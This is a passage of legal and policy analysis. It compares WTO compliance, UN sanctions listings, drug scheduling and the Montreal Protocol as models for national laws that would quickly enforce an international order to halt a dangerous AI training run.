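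Their main argument was that the EU had acted unlawfully by keeping the banana scheme after the deadline. Like Van Parys's, it failed because the courts would not test the scheme against WTO law, even to award damages. They also argued that, even if the EU had acted lawfully, a few firms should not bear the cost of a policy adopted for everyone's benefit. The lower EU court accepted that the EU could be liable for lawful conduct if the damage was both "unusual" (beyond the normal risks of the trade) and "special" (falling disproportionately on a particular group). But it held that retaliation is one of the normal risks of exporting, so the damage was not unusual.

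On appeal, the Court rejected even the principle of liability for lawful legislation. The European Court of Justice's press release, *The Community cannot be called upon to make good damage* (2008), explains that the member states' legal systems agree that public authorities must pay for unlawful acts, but do not agree on liability for lawful legislation. Such legislation might create liability only if it impairs the very substance of property rights or of the freedom to pursue a trade in a disproportionate and intolerable way, perhaps because it provides no compensation. A share of an export market is not property for this purpose. If a regulator halted a training run, the developer could argue that its position is stronger, since it owns or leases the computers and the halt restricts its own business directly.

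### Do the reasons survive the deadline?

Critics of *Van Parys* reply that once the compliance deadline has passed, a government can negotiate little except the terms on which it keeps breaking the rules. The WTO's dispute rules support this view, because they make compensation and retaliation temporary and rank full compliance above both.

Governments have nevertheless kept bargaining after their deadlines. The EU settled the banana dispute with the United States in 2001, more than two years late. The two sides settled the beef dispute in 2009, ten years late, with a deal that let the EU keep its hormone ban if it admitted more hormone-free beef. If a judge had struck down the ban in 1999, that deal would have been impossible. So the Court was right about how WTO members behave, although the critics have the better reading of what the members promised.

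The argument from negotiation is a much weaker justification for the result in FIAMM's case. An award of damages would have left the banana scheme in place, and by 2008 the dispute with Washington had been over for seven years. An award would instead have made it more expensive to ignore the next ruling. Alemanno, then a legal secretary at the Court writing in a personal capacity, accepts that liability for lawful acts would have reduced the EU's discretion, but considers the outcome hard on "innocent bystanders". *Remedying European Legal Pluralism* argues that such liability would have been the better solution. It would have let the EU keep the policy at the expense of taxpayers rather than two Italian manufacturers.

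Reciprocity is a sound observation about trading partners but a rather circular ground for a judgment, because if each court waits for the others to apply the rules first, none will. The freedom of the political branches is probably the main argument, since bargaining and reciprocity both describe what the EU would lose without it. But every binding treaty limits that freedom, including the one in *Kupferberg*. Antoniadis (2005), in *The Chiquita and Van Parys judgments*, defends the Court on legal as well as political grounds and attributes part of the criticism of it to misunderstandings.

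### When the EU writes the obligation into its own law

The Court does apply trade law when EU legislation refers to it or is meant to carry it out. In *Fediol* (1989), European seed-oil producers had complained about Argentina's export practices under an EU regulation that expressly referred to international trade rules, so the Court was willing to check how the Commission, the EU's executive, had interpreted GATT. In *Nakajima* (1991), a Japanese printer manufacturer challenged the EU's general regulation on anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that exporters sell abroad below their normal value. The EU had adopted the regulation to carry out a GATT code, so the Court checked the regulation against that code. Both challengers lost on the merits, but the Court examined their trade-law arguments, which it did not do for Van Parys.

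Rusal Armenal, an Armenian producer of aluminium foil, tried to use the *Nakajima* exception after the EU imposed a 13.4% duty on its foil in 2009. Armenia had joined the WTO in 2003, but the EU's regulation still listed it as a non-market economy, so officials could calculate the "normal" price of its foil from prices in another country, and they chose Turkey. Rusal argued that WTO rules did not permit this method for Armenia, and that the EU had promised in the regulation's preamble to bring the language of the WTO agreements into EU law "as far as possible". The lower court agreed and annulled the duty.

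The Commission appealed, arguing that the method came from the EU's own policy of encouraging market reforms, not from the WTO. The European Court of Justice agreed in *European Commission v Rusal Armenal ZAO* (2015). It held that the specific provision under challenge must itself show that the legislature meant to implement a particular WTO obligation, and that a general statement in a preamble is not enough. The Court set aside the annulment and sent Rusal's remaining arguments back to the lower court (Bullock, 2015). It took the same approach in *Changmao* (2022), where a Chinese producer of the sweetener aspartame had relied on the terms of China's accession to the WTO.

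Judges therefore could not apply a treaty's findings if an EU regulation on AI merely welcomed the treaty in its preamble. The regulation's operative articles would have to state the duty to halt training. Governments face a greater threat from the Commission than from private litigants, because the Commission can sue a member state for breaching an agreement that binds the EU. In *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the Court held that a Hungarian law on foreign universities broke WTO rules on services. By then the law was more than three years old, and its main target, the Central European University, had moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

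EU officials can comply much faster when a regulation already gives them the power to act. Under a 2015 regulation, the Commission may repeal or amend an anti-dumping duty after an adverse WTO ruling, whichever it considers appropriate. On 12 February 2016, the WTO found for the second time that the EU's duty on Chinese screws and bolts broke the rules. The Commission repealed the duty on 26 February. At that speed, a finding on day 40 would stop a training run on day 54. But the Commission had known about the problem for years. After the first ruling, in July 2011, the EU took fourteen months to respond with a lower duty, which the WTO then rejected.

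The repeal did not help firms that already owed the duty. Rotho Blaas, an Italian importer, had declared its screws as Thai, but customs officers concluded that 75% of them were Chinese and billed it for the duty. In *Rotho Blaas* (2018), the firm argued before the European Court of Justice that the WTO rulings made the duty invalid from the start. The judges repeated that nobody can use a WTO ruling to challenge an EU regulation. The 2015 regulation also normally rules out refunds.

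### The American statute

The Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994, which approved the WTO agreements for the United States, also sets their effect in US courts, so judges there need not ask whether the agreements are self-executing. Section 102 gives the agreements no effect where they conflict with a federal statute. Only the US government may base a claim or a defence on them, or challenge an official act as inconsistent with them. The government can also sue to have a conflicting state law declared invalid. The Council of the EU tried to create a similar exclusion in the preamble to its decision approving the agreements, as Bronckers and Kuijper (2004) point out. In *Portugal v Council*, the EU Court of Justice reached its conclusion on other grounds and cited the preamble only as confirmation.

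US courts have applied the Act firmly. In *Corus Staal BV v. Department of Commerce* (2005), a Dutch steelmaker challenged an anti-dumping duty that the US Commerce Department had calculated by "zeroing", which counts every sale at a dumped price but treats sales above the normal price as zero instead of letting them offset the others. Corus cited WTO rulings against zeroing and the old principle that judges should, where possible, read statutes consistently with the country's international obligations. The federal appeals court refused to overturn the practice. It held that WTO rulings did not bind the United States and that it would not act on one until the political branches had adopted it through the procedure set by Congress.

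Section 129 of the Act provides that route in individual anti-dumping and subsidy cases. After an adverse ruling, the US Trade Representative, the President's chief trade negotiator, can ask the Commerce Department to issue a new determination within 180 days that would comply with the ruling. The Trade Representative then consults Congress's trade committees and may order the department to put all or part of the new determination into effect, or may decline to do so. The change applies only to goods that enter the country on or after the date of that order. Affected companies can challenge the result in the US Court of International Trade.

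Corus eventually won this way. In 2006 the WTO ruled against US zeroing in a case the EU had brought. Commerce recalculated Corus's duty without zeroing, got a rate of zero, and revoked the duty from April 2007. Corus had made much the same objection in a US court and lost in January 2005.

Section 129 would be far too slow if it were copied into an AI statute unchanged. If the official in the Trade Representative's role asked for a new determination on day 40, the agency could deliver it as late as day 220, more than four months after the training run had ended. The official could also decline to act. Section 102 would be more useful to copy. Its bar on defences would prevent a developer from arguing that a halt order misapplied the treaty, so the developer could contest the order only under US law. The government could also keep control of enforcement.

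### A halt that leaves nothing to negotiate

Suppose the company in the hypothetical trains its model in the EU, and the treaty requires a halt with no option to pay compensation and continue. The argument from negotiation would then largely disappear, because a developer could finish its model during talks about compensation, and concessions on other subjects would not make the model less dangerous. Governments would have to bargain before the finding, for instance through the veto that the draft by Scher and colleagues gives each member of the Executive Council.

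Reciprocity would matter more for training halts than it does in trade. If European judges enforced halts while American and Chinese courts left them to their governments, a European developer could lose its lead to a foreign rival that was still training. The EU's political branches would then have good reason to want the same freedom as their American and Chinese counterparts. The treaty could largely remove this concern by requiring every party to make halts enforceable in its courts, since *Portugal v Council* allows the parties to agree on what effect a treaty has in their domestic law.

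Even then, direct effect might be ill-suited to stopping a company. Antoniadis gives the classic definition, under which direct effect grants individuals rights that national courts must uphold. A halt would impose a duty on a private party, and EU courts are reluctant to do that without legislation. In *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987), Dutch prosecutors charged a company that had stocked carbonated tap water for sale as mineral water. They relied on an EU directive that the Netherlands had failed to implement in time. The Court held that a state cannot use an unimplemented directive against a private person. The case concerned a directive rather than a treaty, but a developer would certainly cite it, and a judge asked to stop a training run based only on an international finding would probably find it persuasive.

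The EU would do better to adopt a regulation in advance, modelled on the 2015 one. The 2015 regulation lets the Commission choose whether to act, but the new one should require it to order a halt to training within a few days of a finding.

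## UN sanctions listings: immediate duties for private firms

The EU already has a regulation that turns an international decision on terrorist finance into duties for private firms within days. A committee of the UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations linked to al-Qaida and ISIL (Islamic State). Council resolutions oblige every UN member to freeze the assets of anyone on the list "without delay". Private banks hold most of that money, so national law has to make them freeze it, much as it would have to make private developers halt AI training.

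### One listing in three jurisdictions

On 26 March 2026 the committee listed Sami Jasim al-Jaburi, an Iraqi who had overseen ISIL's finances, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026). The United Nations also announced the listing of Abd El Hamid al-Khatouni, ISIL's financial management officer, that day.

The United Kingdom followed a day later, on 27 March, when the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) added both men to the UK list and gave the UN as the source of the designation. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 already required regulations that carry out UN sanctions to treat the people the UN names as designated, so no minister had to weigh the evidence again. The FCDO's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) states that a bank that knows, or has "reasonable cause to suspect", that it holds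 a listed person's funds must freeze them, refuse to deal with them unless it has a licence or an exception applies, and report to the Treasury's sanctions office. Failure to comply can be a crime.

The EU took six days to apply the UN listings. Its Regulation 881/2002 freezes the funds of everyone named in an annex, which the European Commission can amend. Once the UN committee has listed someone and supplied its reasons, the Commission must add the name. It then sends the reasons to the listed person and considers any reply, while the freeze stays in place. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/819* (2026) added the two men. A senior civil servant signed it, and it took effect on 1 April, the day it was published. It was the 355th amendment of the 2002 regulation, and the Commission had reached the 359th by 20 August. EU courts can annul such a freeze.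 In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled Regulation 881/2002 as far as it concerned the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, because he had had no chance to answer the case against him.

Six days is quick for a legislature but leaves time to move money by bank transfer. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, interprets "without delay" as ideally within hours. In the hypothetical, training would halt on day 41 under the British interval and on day 46 under the EU interval.

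The United States sanctioned both men before the UN did. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocked al-Jaburi's property in September 2015, as one of fifteen people covered by its *Sanctions Actions Pursuant to Executive Orders 13224* (2015). The US Treasury (2023) designated al-Khatouni, whose name it spells al-Khatuni, in January 2023. The UN listings came about ten and a half years and three years later, respectively. These dates show how closely the United States watches ISIL's financiers, but not how fast it would react to a UN listing it had not anticipated. Such a listing has no automatic effect in US law, so a US bank may keep serving the customer until OFAC acts.

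### The American statutes

President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13224, the basis for both US designations, twelve days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The order rests partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA requires the President to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" before using its powers. It covers property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so it is an awkward basis for stopping a US company's training run on US soil.

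The order also rests on section 5 of the UN Participation Act of 1945, which appears in the US Code as *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*. Section 5 applies when the Security Council calls on the United States to apply measures under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions short of armed force. The President may then prohibit economic relations and communications between foreign countries or their nationals and anyone under US jurisdiction, and does not need to declare an emergency first. Section 5 also has none of IEEPA's exemptions for travel, donations, personal communications and informational materials, according to TURBOFAC's compliance commentary, *United Nations Participation Act of 1945 (UNPA)*.

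Under section 5 the President "may" act, and he decides when. President Johnson issued his order about three weeks after the Council imposed an embargo on Rhodesia in December 1966. The Council imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda on 17 May 1994, and President Clinton's order took effect nine days later. At that speed, a finding on day 40 would stop a training run on day 49. Clinton's order also authorised the Secretaries of State and Commerce to carry out later UN arms embargoes without waiting for a presidential signature, though they must still issue the rules for each one.

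The President could not use section 5 in the hypothetical, because the finding would come from an AI treaty's technical body and not from the Security Council. Even if the Council adopted the finding, a US company that trains a model in the United States on its own computers may have few dealings with foreigners for the President to prohibit.

An AI statute should borrow from sanctions law the rule that everyone who deals with a listed person must comply with the freeze, which lets it work without that person's cooperation. The US Treasury extends the freeze to companies in which blocked persons own 50 per cent or more. If a statute listed a training run in the same way, the cloud provider renting out the computers would have to cut off the developer's access, whatever the developer's management decided. This would be less effective against a developer that owns its data centre, though the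 statute could also bind the companies that supply the centre with electricity and maintenance.

### When the UN's decision met the courts

Banks obey UN listings because domestic law requires them to. In 1971 the Security Council called on states to avoid dealings with South Africa that might entrench its authority over Namibia, which it was occupying unlawfully. The Fouke Company, an American fur processor, wanted to import Namibian sealskins, and US Commerce Department officials went to South Africa in 1973 and 1974 to discuss the seal harvest. The State Department's deputy secretary told Commerce in writing that an official visit to Namibia would conflict with US obligations. Charles Diggs, a member of Congress, and others sued to stop the contacts.

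The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976). It assumed that the resolution bound the United States but held that citizens could not enforce it in court without implementing legislation. The resolution addressed governments and concerned foreign relations, and the court considered "entrenchment" a diplomatic standard outside American judges' experience.

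A finding that a named training run must stop would be much easier to apply. The D.C. Circuit also left open whether a Council decision could be self-executing, and noted that the executive had not argued that the one before it was. In the hypothetical, the executive would make that argument, but *Medellín* has since made it harder. UN members "agree to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions under Article 25 of the Charter, and the Supreme Court would probably read those words as it read Article 94 in that case.

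Congress can also end a UN decision's force in US law. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), the same appeals court refused relief to people who wanted the Rhodesian embargo enforced, because a later act of Congress had overridden the embargo by reopening the US market to Rhodesian chromium. Congress did not restore the ban until March 1977.

British ministers lost a court challenge to asset-freezing orders even though they had made them under a statute. Section 1 of the United Nations Act 1946 let the government make any orders "necessary or expedient" to carry out Security Council measures, and Parliament could neither debate nor reject them. In 2006 the Treasury used this power to make two orders. The Terrorism Order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The Al-Qaida and Taliban Order automatically froze the assets of anyone on the UN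 list. Hani Youssef was on that list at the request of a government that the UN did not identify. The UK government had tried and failed to have him removed, but its own order kept his assets frozen.

In *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others (FC)* (2010), the UK Supreme Court struck down the Terrorism Order unanimously and the Al-Qaida Order's automatic freeze by six votes to one. It held that general words in a statute do not authorise ministers to override fundamental rights. The Terrorism Order went further than the UN required because it allowed freezes on reasonable suspicion, which the Security Council's resolutions did not mention. The Al-Qaida Order went no further than the UN required, but it left listed people with no court in which to contest their listing. In the leading judgment, Lord Hope noted that members of both Houses of Parliament had spoken in the 1946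 debates of sanctions against aggressor states, and that nobody had suggested the Council might require governments to coerce their own citizens.

Lord Brown, dissenting on the Al-Qaida Order, replied that the lack of a court hearing was an unavoidable result of the UN's rules and that an act of Parliament would have the same defect. He was probably right about the cause, but the majority held that Parliament, not the Treasury, had to decide whether to accept that defect.

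The Treasury then asked the UK Supreme Court to suspend the effect of its ruling. The judges refused on 4 February 2010, a week after the main judgment, as TheCourt.ca's *HMT v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed (UKSC)* recounts. Six days later, Parliament passed a temporary act to keep the suspects' assets frozen. The 2018 Act avoids the 1946 Act's weakness by expressly providing for automatic designation. A person on the UN list can ask the Foreign Secretary to use best endeavours to have their name removed, and can ask a court to review a refusal.

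### The return of sanctions on Iran

The sanctions the UN restored against Iran in September 2025 were a larger test than a single listing because they covered whole sectors of trade. The Security Council had lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal, but any participant in the deal could give notice that Iran was in serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The Council's members designed this procedure so that a veto could not protect Iran, as JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* explains.

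France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August. A draft by China and Russia proposing a six-month delay failed, according to Yeni Safak's *EU reimposes sanctions on Iran over nuclear activities* (2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, when it was already 28 September in Brussels.

The EU adopted six legal instruments on 29 September. Four took effect that day and two, including the main trade regulation, on the 30th, according to Steptoe's *The EU Reimposes Nuclear-Related Sanctions on Iran*. Together they froze the assets of more than 200 people and organisations, some of them on the EU's own initiative. The UK's amended trade regulations came into force on 1 October. The United States had nothing to re-enact because it had restored its own sanctions in 2018 after leaving the deal, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions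 Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025). On 17 October, the Council of the EU (2025) announced that ten other European states, including Norway, Serbia and Ukraine, had promised to bring their national policies into line. Russia and China declared the procedure invalid and did not consider themselves bound.

European officials did this in two or three days because they had a month's notice of the date and earlier texts to restore. The EU's main regulation on Iran dates from 2012, and the British one from 2019. A legislature writing rules for AI training from scratch would have neither advantage.

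The rule on the veto would suit an AI treaty. If the draft by Scher and colleagues adopted the rule, a pause order would stand unless the Executive Council voted to lift it, and no single member could block the order. The thirty days' notice would suit a treaty much less well, because notice given on day 40 would postpone the halt to day 70. The UK also issued four licences for winding down or continuing particular business, and the EU let companies perform most existing contracts until 1 January 2026, three months after the trade ban began. A developer given the same three months would finish its training run weeks before the deadline.

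### A clause for a listed training run

National legislation could put dangerous training runs on a list that private firms must act on at once, much as it does with terrorist financiers. The statute would need roughly the following provisions.

1. **Enabling power.** The act should forbid any person to continue, or knowingly supply, a training run on the international body's list as it stands from time to time. It should state that the ban covers domestic companies and purely domestic activity, since section 5 is doubtful on that point and British judges would not infer it from general words.

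2. **The list.** Banks identify al-Jaburi by his aliases, two dates of birth and the number of an identity card. An entry for a training run could give the developer, the data centre, the start date and a digital fingerprint of the latest checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the partly trained model. It should also cover any run that continues from that checkpoint, or the developer could move the files and start again under another name. Congress met a similar problem with Rhodesian chromium, which could reach the United States inside steel from other countries. From 1977 it required importers of such steel to produce a certificate of origin. Companies that sell AI models could likewise have to certify that no model of theirs descends from a listed run.

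3. **Notice.** The duty should begin for the developer when the national agency serves the entry on it, within 24 hours of the finding, and for suppliers when the agency publishes the entry. Mohammed al-Ghabra, one of the men in the *Ahmed* case, learned that the Treasury suspected him of facilitating terrorism but that the details were too sensitive to disclose. A developer should receive at least the test results behind the finding, with any instructions for misuse removed.

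4. **Licences.** Clinton's Rwanda order prohibited sales even under contracts and permits that predated it, and a halt should do the same. The agency could license the developer to save a checkpoint, run safety tests and keep other customers' work going in the same data centre. It should have no power to license further training without the international body's consent, because a government could otherwise use licences to protect a national champion.

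5. **Penalties.** Under section 5 a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The prison term might deter executives, but the fine is tiny beside the cost of a large run. IEEPA also allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction, without proof of intent. Until 2010, section 5 provided for forfeiture of property involved in a violation, including ships and aircraft. An AI statute could revive that idea for any version of the model that the developer trained after the listing, which would remove the main reason to defy the halt.

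6. **Review and delisting.** A court should hear the developer within days, with the halt in force meanwhile, and should be able to lift it if the evidence does not support the finding. The government would then be in breach of the treaty, but a statute that denied the developer any hearing would be open to the objection that succeeded in *Ahmed*. When the international body removes a run from its list, the domestic duty should end at the same moment. In March 2026, after the UN delisted the Syrian group Al-Nusrah Front, the FCDO removed it from the UK list on the 2nd, while the European Commission (2026) published its own removal on the 10th. A developer wrongly halted would be paying for idle computers through a delay like that.

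## Drug scheduling: an international listing in place of a domestic finding

Unlike a sanctions listing, which covers a named person or organisation, a drug listing covers a substance, whoever makes or holds it. Two UN treaties, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971, each contain four lists of drugs, called schedules. The United States has five schedules under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, and US schedule I carries the tightest controls. Before adding a drug to a US schedule, the government normally has to find, on scientific evidence, that people are liable to abuse it. When the 1961 convention requires a drug to be controlled, section 201(d) of the Act lets the international listing replace that finding.

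### From expert advice to a vote in Vienna

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 states, decides which drugs go on the treaty schedules. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises it through an expert committee, which reviews each drug's effects and the evidence of abuse. According to WHO (2025), no other body has a treaty mandate to give the Commission health recommendations. Under the 1961 convention, the Commission may reject WHO's advice to list a drug, but it cannot list one that WHO has not recommended. Listing a drug requires a majority of the members voting under the 1961 convention and two-thirds of all members under the 1971 convention.

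The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues divides the work between experts and governments in a similar way, but no member of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs has a veto. A government that objects to a drug's listing can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review it, and the listing stays in force during the review.

### An order without findings

In the ordinary US procedure, the Attorney General asks the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation. The department's scientific conclusions bind him, and if it recommends against controlling a drug, he cannot control it. He must also offer a formal hearing.

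Section 201(d)(1), codified at 21 U.S.C. § 811(d)(1), removes all these steps "if control is required by United States obligations under international treaties" that were in effect on 27 October 1970. The Attorney General then "shall issue an order" controlling the drug under whichever US schedule he considers "most appropriate to carry out such obligations". He does so "without regard to" the usual findings and procedures.

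The 1970 date fixes which treaties count, but the lists in those treaties can still grow. According to the House committee report on the bill, the clause would cover obligations arising later from changes to the 1961 convention's schedules. Congress thus made a dynamic reference to the lists but kept control over which treaties the clause covers. An AI statute could do the same by naming one treaty and accepting its future findings. Whether Congress may delegate this much is disputed, and Pennington and Zorn (2023) argue in *The Controlled Substances Act* that it may not.

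The US Attorney General still has to sign the order. He could delay or refuse, though the statute's "shall" leaves him no lawful choice about whether to act. If somebody harmed by the delay sued, a court could in principle order him to sign. In the European Union, by contrast, a change to the UN schedules automatically extends the list of drugs whose trafficking member states must punish.

### Two nitazenes

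Nitazenes are synthetic opioids with effects like those of fentanyl. They reached the recreational market in 2019, and two of them, N-pyrrolidino metonitazene and N-pyrrolidino protonitazene, appeared in 2023. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) permanently controlled both in an order, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026). The DEA signs such orders because the Attorney General has delegated his scheduling power to it.

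| Date | Step | Days from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | WHO recommends listing both drugs | 111 before |
| 12 March 2025 | The Commission votes to add them to UN Schedule I | 0 |
| 9 June 2025 | The UN notifies governments | 89 |
| 15 August 2025 | DEA places both temporarily in US schedule I | 156 |
| 12 January 2026 | DEA publishes the permanent order under section 201(d)(1) | 306 |
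| 11 February 2026 | The permanent order takes effect | 336 |

*CND decision on international control of four nitazenes enters into force* (2025), from the UN drugs office (UNODC), confirms that the listing bound each government when it received the UN's notice. If the vote had been a finding, made on day 40, about a training run, the notice would have gone out on day 129, more than five weeks after the run had ended.

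DEA issued the temporary order of August under a separate power, not on the basis of the treaty. That power lets DEA control a drug for a limited time when this is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", and it requires a domestic finding. DEA had made such a finding in July 2024 for two other nitazenes on which the Commission voted the same day, before WHO had given its advice, according to the permanent order in the Federal Register (2025). The emergency power is not especially quick either. DEA announced in June 2025 that it intended to control seven more nitazenes, and the resulting order, DEA (2025), took effect 111 days later.

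The treaty route saves more time at the permanent stage. DEA temporarily controlled butonitazene and two related drugs in April 2022. It then followed the ordinary procedure, with a health department recommendation, and published the permanent rule thirty months later, in October 2024 (DEA 2024). The two nitazenes in the table, which were controlled through the treaty route, took five months. Section 201(d)(1) sets no deadline, and DEA had little reason to hurry while a temporary order was in force, but it could lawfully have signed the permanent order on the day the UN's notice arrived. An AI statute would need to require the agency to act on such a notice within a set number of hours.

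Since 15 August 2025, a company that makes either drug has needed a DEA registration. It may generally produce no more than its DEA quota, and it must store the drug under prescribed security, take an inventory when it starts and every two years after that, report to DEA, and use official order forms for sales. Possessing any quantity outside these rules is unlawful. Trafficking in a schedule I drug can bring up to 20 years in prison for a first offence, and a company can be fined up to $5 million. Registration would be worth copying for AI, because a regulator with an existing register of large training runs would know on day 40 whom to serve with the order.

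### The longer route for psychotropic drugs

The 1971 convention, which covers hallucinogens, stimulants and sedatives among other drugs, came too late for section 201(d)(1). Congress declared in the U.S. Code that this convention "is not self-executing", and in 1978 it added a procedure that gives the health department much more say:

1. Before the Commission votes, the Secretary of State passes the proposal to the health department, which publishes a summary and invites comments. The department's recommendation then binds the US delegate.
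2. After a listing, the department consults the Attorney General and determines whether existing US controls already satisfy it.
3. If they do not and the department agrees with the listing, it recommends that the Attorney General start the ordinary procedure, with findings and a hearing.
4. If the department disagrees, it can ask the State Department to file a "notice of qualified acceptance", which limits what the United States has to do, and to seek a review by the Economic and Social Council. It can also recommend extra controls of its own.
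5. If the ordinary procedure will overrun the treaty's deadline of 180 days, the Attorney General "shall issue a temporary order" under US schedule IV or V, the two least strict. He must choose whichever is "most appropriate to carry out the minimum United States obligations". He must issue a similar order while a US objection is pending, and that order expires if the review reverses the listing and the treaty no longer requires such control.

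Interested persons can comment on the terms of the orders in step 5, but the Attorney General needs no scientific findings to issue them.

Some international listings change nothing in US law. In March 2025 the Commission added carisoprodol, a muscle relaxant, to Schedule IV of the 1971 convention, as UNODC reported. DEA had already placed it in US schedule IV by a rule published in December 2011, so existing US controls were probably sufficient.

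A government can contest a drug's listing without breaking the treaty if it applies minimum controls while its objection is pending. This works for drugs because the eventual decision still matters even if a manufacturer has kept operating under light controls. An AI developer allowed to keep training under similar controls would finish its model, so an AI statute would have to impose the full halt while the objection was pending.

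Step 1 would transfer better. A US testing agency could hear the developer while the international body was still evaluating the model, which would leave less to argue about after day 40. If the agency's conclusion also bound the US delegate, a President would find it harder to veto a pause order just to protect an American company.

### How far the treaty decides the schedule

In 1972 the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) asked the government to remove marijuana from control or move it from US schedule I to V. DEA's predecessor refused to accept the petition, citing the 1961 convention. After a court sent the case back, DEA conceded that the convention would allow schedule II for the plant's flowering tops and resin, and lower schedules for separated leaves. But it kept everything in schedule I, relying on a one-page letter in which a health official wrote that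 marijuana had no accepted medical use.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this reading in *National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1977). Judge J. Skelly Wright held that section 201(d) lets the Attorney General set only the minimum schedule that satisfies the treaty. Identifying that minimum is a legal judgment, and the health department cannot require a less strict schedule. A stricter one requires the department's evaluation and the ordinary procedure. Wright relied on the words "to carry out such obligations", which Congress could have left out if it had wanted the Attorney General to choose freely. He also noted that treaties covered the vast majority of drugs in the Act, so on DEA's reading the health department would have lost most of the role that Congress had fought over.

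Judge Roger Robb dissented, writing that the statute "means what it plainly says". In his view, more than one schedule might satisfy the treaty, and the Attorney General could choose among them "without regard to" the health department. Robb's reading fits that phrase better, but it gives the Attorney General more discretion under the treaty exception than under the ordinary procedure. NORML gained little from its victory, since the health department later recommended schedule I and DEA again left marijuana there.

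The nitazene orders seem inconsistent with Wright's opinion. UN Schedule I includes methadone and cocaine, which the United States keeps in US schedule II, so the treaty does not seem to require US schedule I for the nitazenes. DEA chose US schedule I because the drugs have no accepted medical use, citing a health department letter that reported no approved or pending applications for them. Wright had refused to let a similar letter settle how marijuana should be scheduled. Nitazene traffickers are unlikely to bring a test case, but an AI developer ordered to stop training would have a strong reason to challenge a similar order.

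Applied to AI, Wright's rule would let an official order exactly the halt that the finding required, without proving the danger again. An official who also wanted to stop the company's other training runs would have to justify that under domestic law. This division is sensible, and it would leave the developer some grounds to contest an order in court without reopening the international evaluation.

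### Using the treaty power to relax control

In April 2026 Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche used section 201(d)(1) to move marijuana products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, and marijuana covered by a state medical licence, from US schedule I to the less strict schedule III. The order took effect immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). The ordinary procedure for moving marijuana as a whole had been under way since May 2024 and was still unfinished.

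Schedule III alone does not satisfy the 1961 convention, so the order added import and export permits and kept production quotas. NORML proposed a similar combination of a lower schedule and extra rules in the 1970s. DEA argued then that it lacked the authority to adopt one, and Wright did not decide whether it did. Blanche wrote that he saw "several legally viable scheduling options" and chose the one closest to the health department's findings.

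Anyone injured by a scheduling order has 30 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Opponents of the marijuana order asked the D.C. Circuit to do so in May. They included Smart Approaches to Marijuana (*Petition for Review*, 2026) and the states of Nebraska, Indiana, and Louisiana (*Petition for Review*, 2026).

Whatever the court decides, the order shows what "most appropriate" can allow. Under an AI statute with the same wording, a later administration might replace a halt with reporting duties and claim that they satisfy the treaty. Congress could prevent this by making the halt the only permitted response until the international body withdraws its finding.

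### A molecule and a capability

Section 201(d)(1) is the closest American model for a halt because it settles the question of danger in advance, and that question would take longest to answer on day 40. The official has to establish only that the treaty requires control, which for a drug means checking a chemical name against a list. DEA's order identifies each nitazene by its structure and also covers its isomers, esters, ethers and salts, and a forensic laboratory can test whether a tablet contains one.

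A capability has no such formula. What a model can do in a test depends on the prompts, the tools it can use and how hard the testers try, so two competent teams may disagree. The model also changes during training, so a result from day 38 may no longer be accurate on day 40. If the treaty required a halt for any model "capable of" some dangerous task, the US official would have to decide whether this model qualified, and that decision would itself be a domestic finding. The international body should therefore name the specific training run to be halted. Signing the order would then be almost as mechanical as it is for a drug. The scientific dispute would take place before the international body, where the developer would need a chance to answer.

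A chemist can evade even a precise chemical definition by altering the molecule slightly. The Commission listed four nitazenes in March 2025, and UNODC (2026) reported two more a year later. Both were among the seven that DEA had already controlled temporarily in October 2025. China, Canada and the United Kingdom control nitazenes as a class, so that such variants are covered too. A developer could evade a listing in the same way, by stopping the listed run and starting a similar one. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body pause a whole class of runs, but somebody would then have to decide which runs belong to the class.

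## The Montreal Protocol and the Clean Air Act

After a drug is listed, licensed companies can usually keep making it under quotas. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments can vote to end the production of a chemical, which is closer to what an international finding would do to a training run. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which private companies such as DuPont made for use in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosols. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. To make the companies stop, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 and put the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge.

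The parties to the Protocol meet every year and can act by amendment, adjustment or decision. The legal force of the result in the US depends on which they use.

### Amendments, adjustments and decisions

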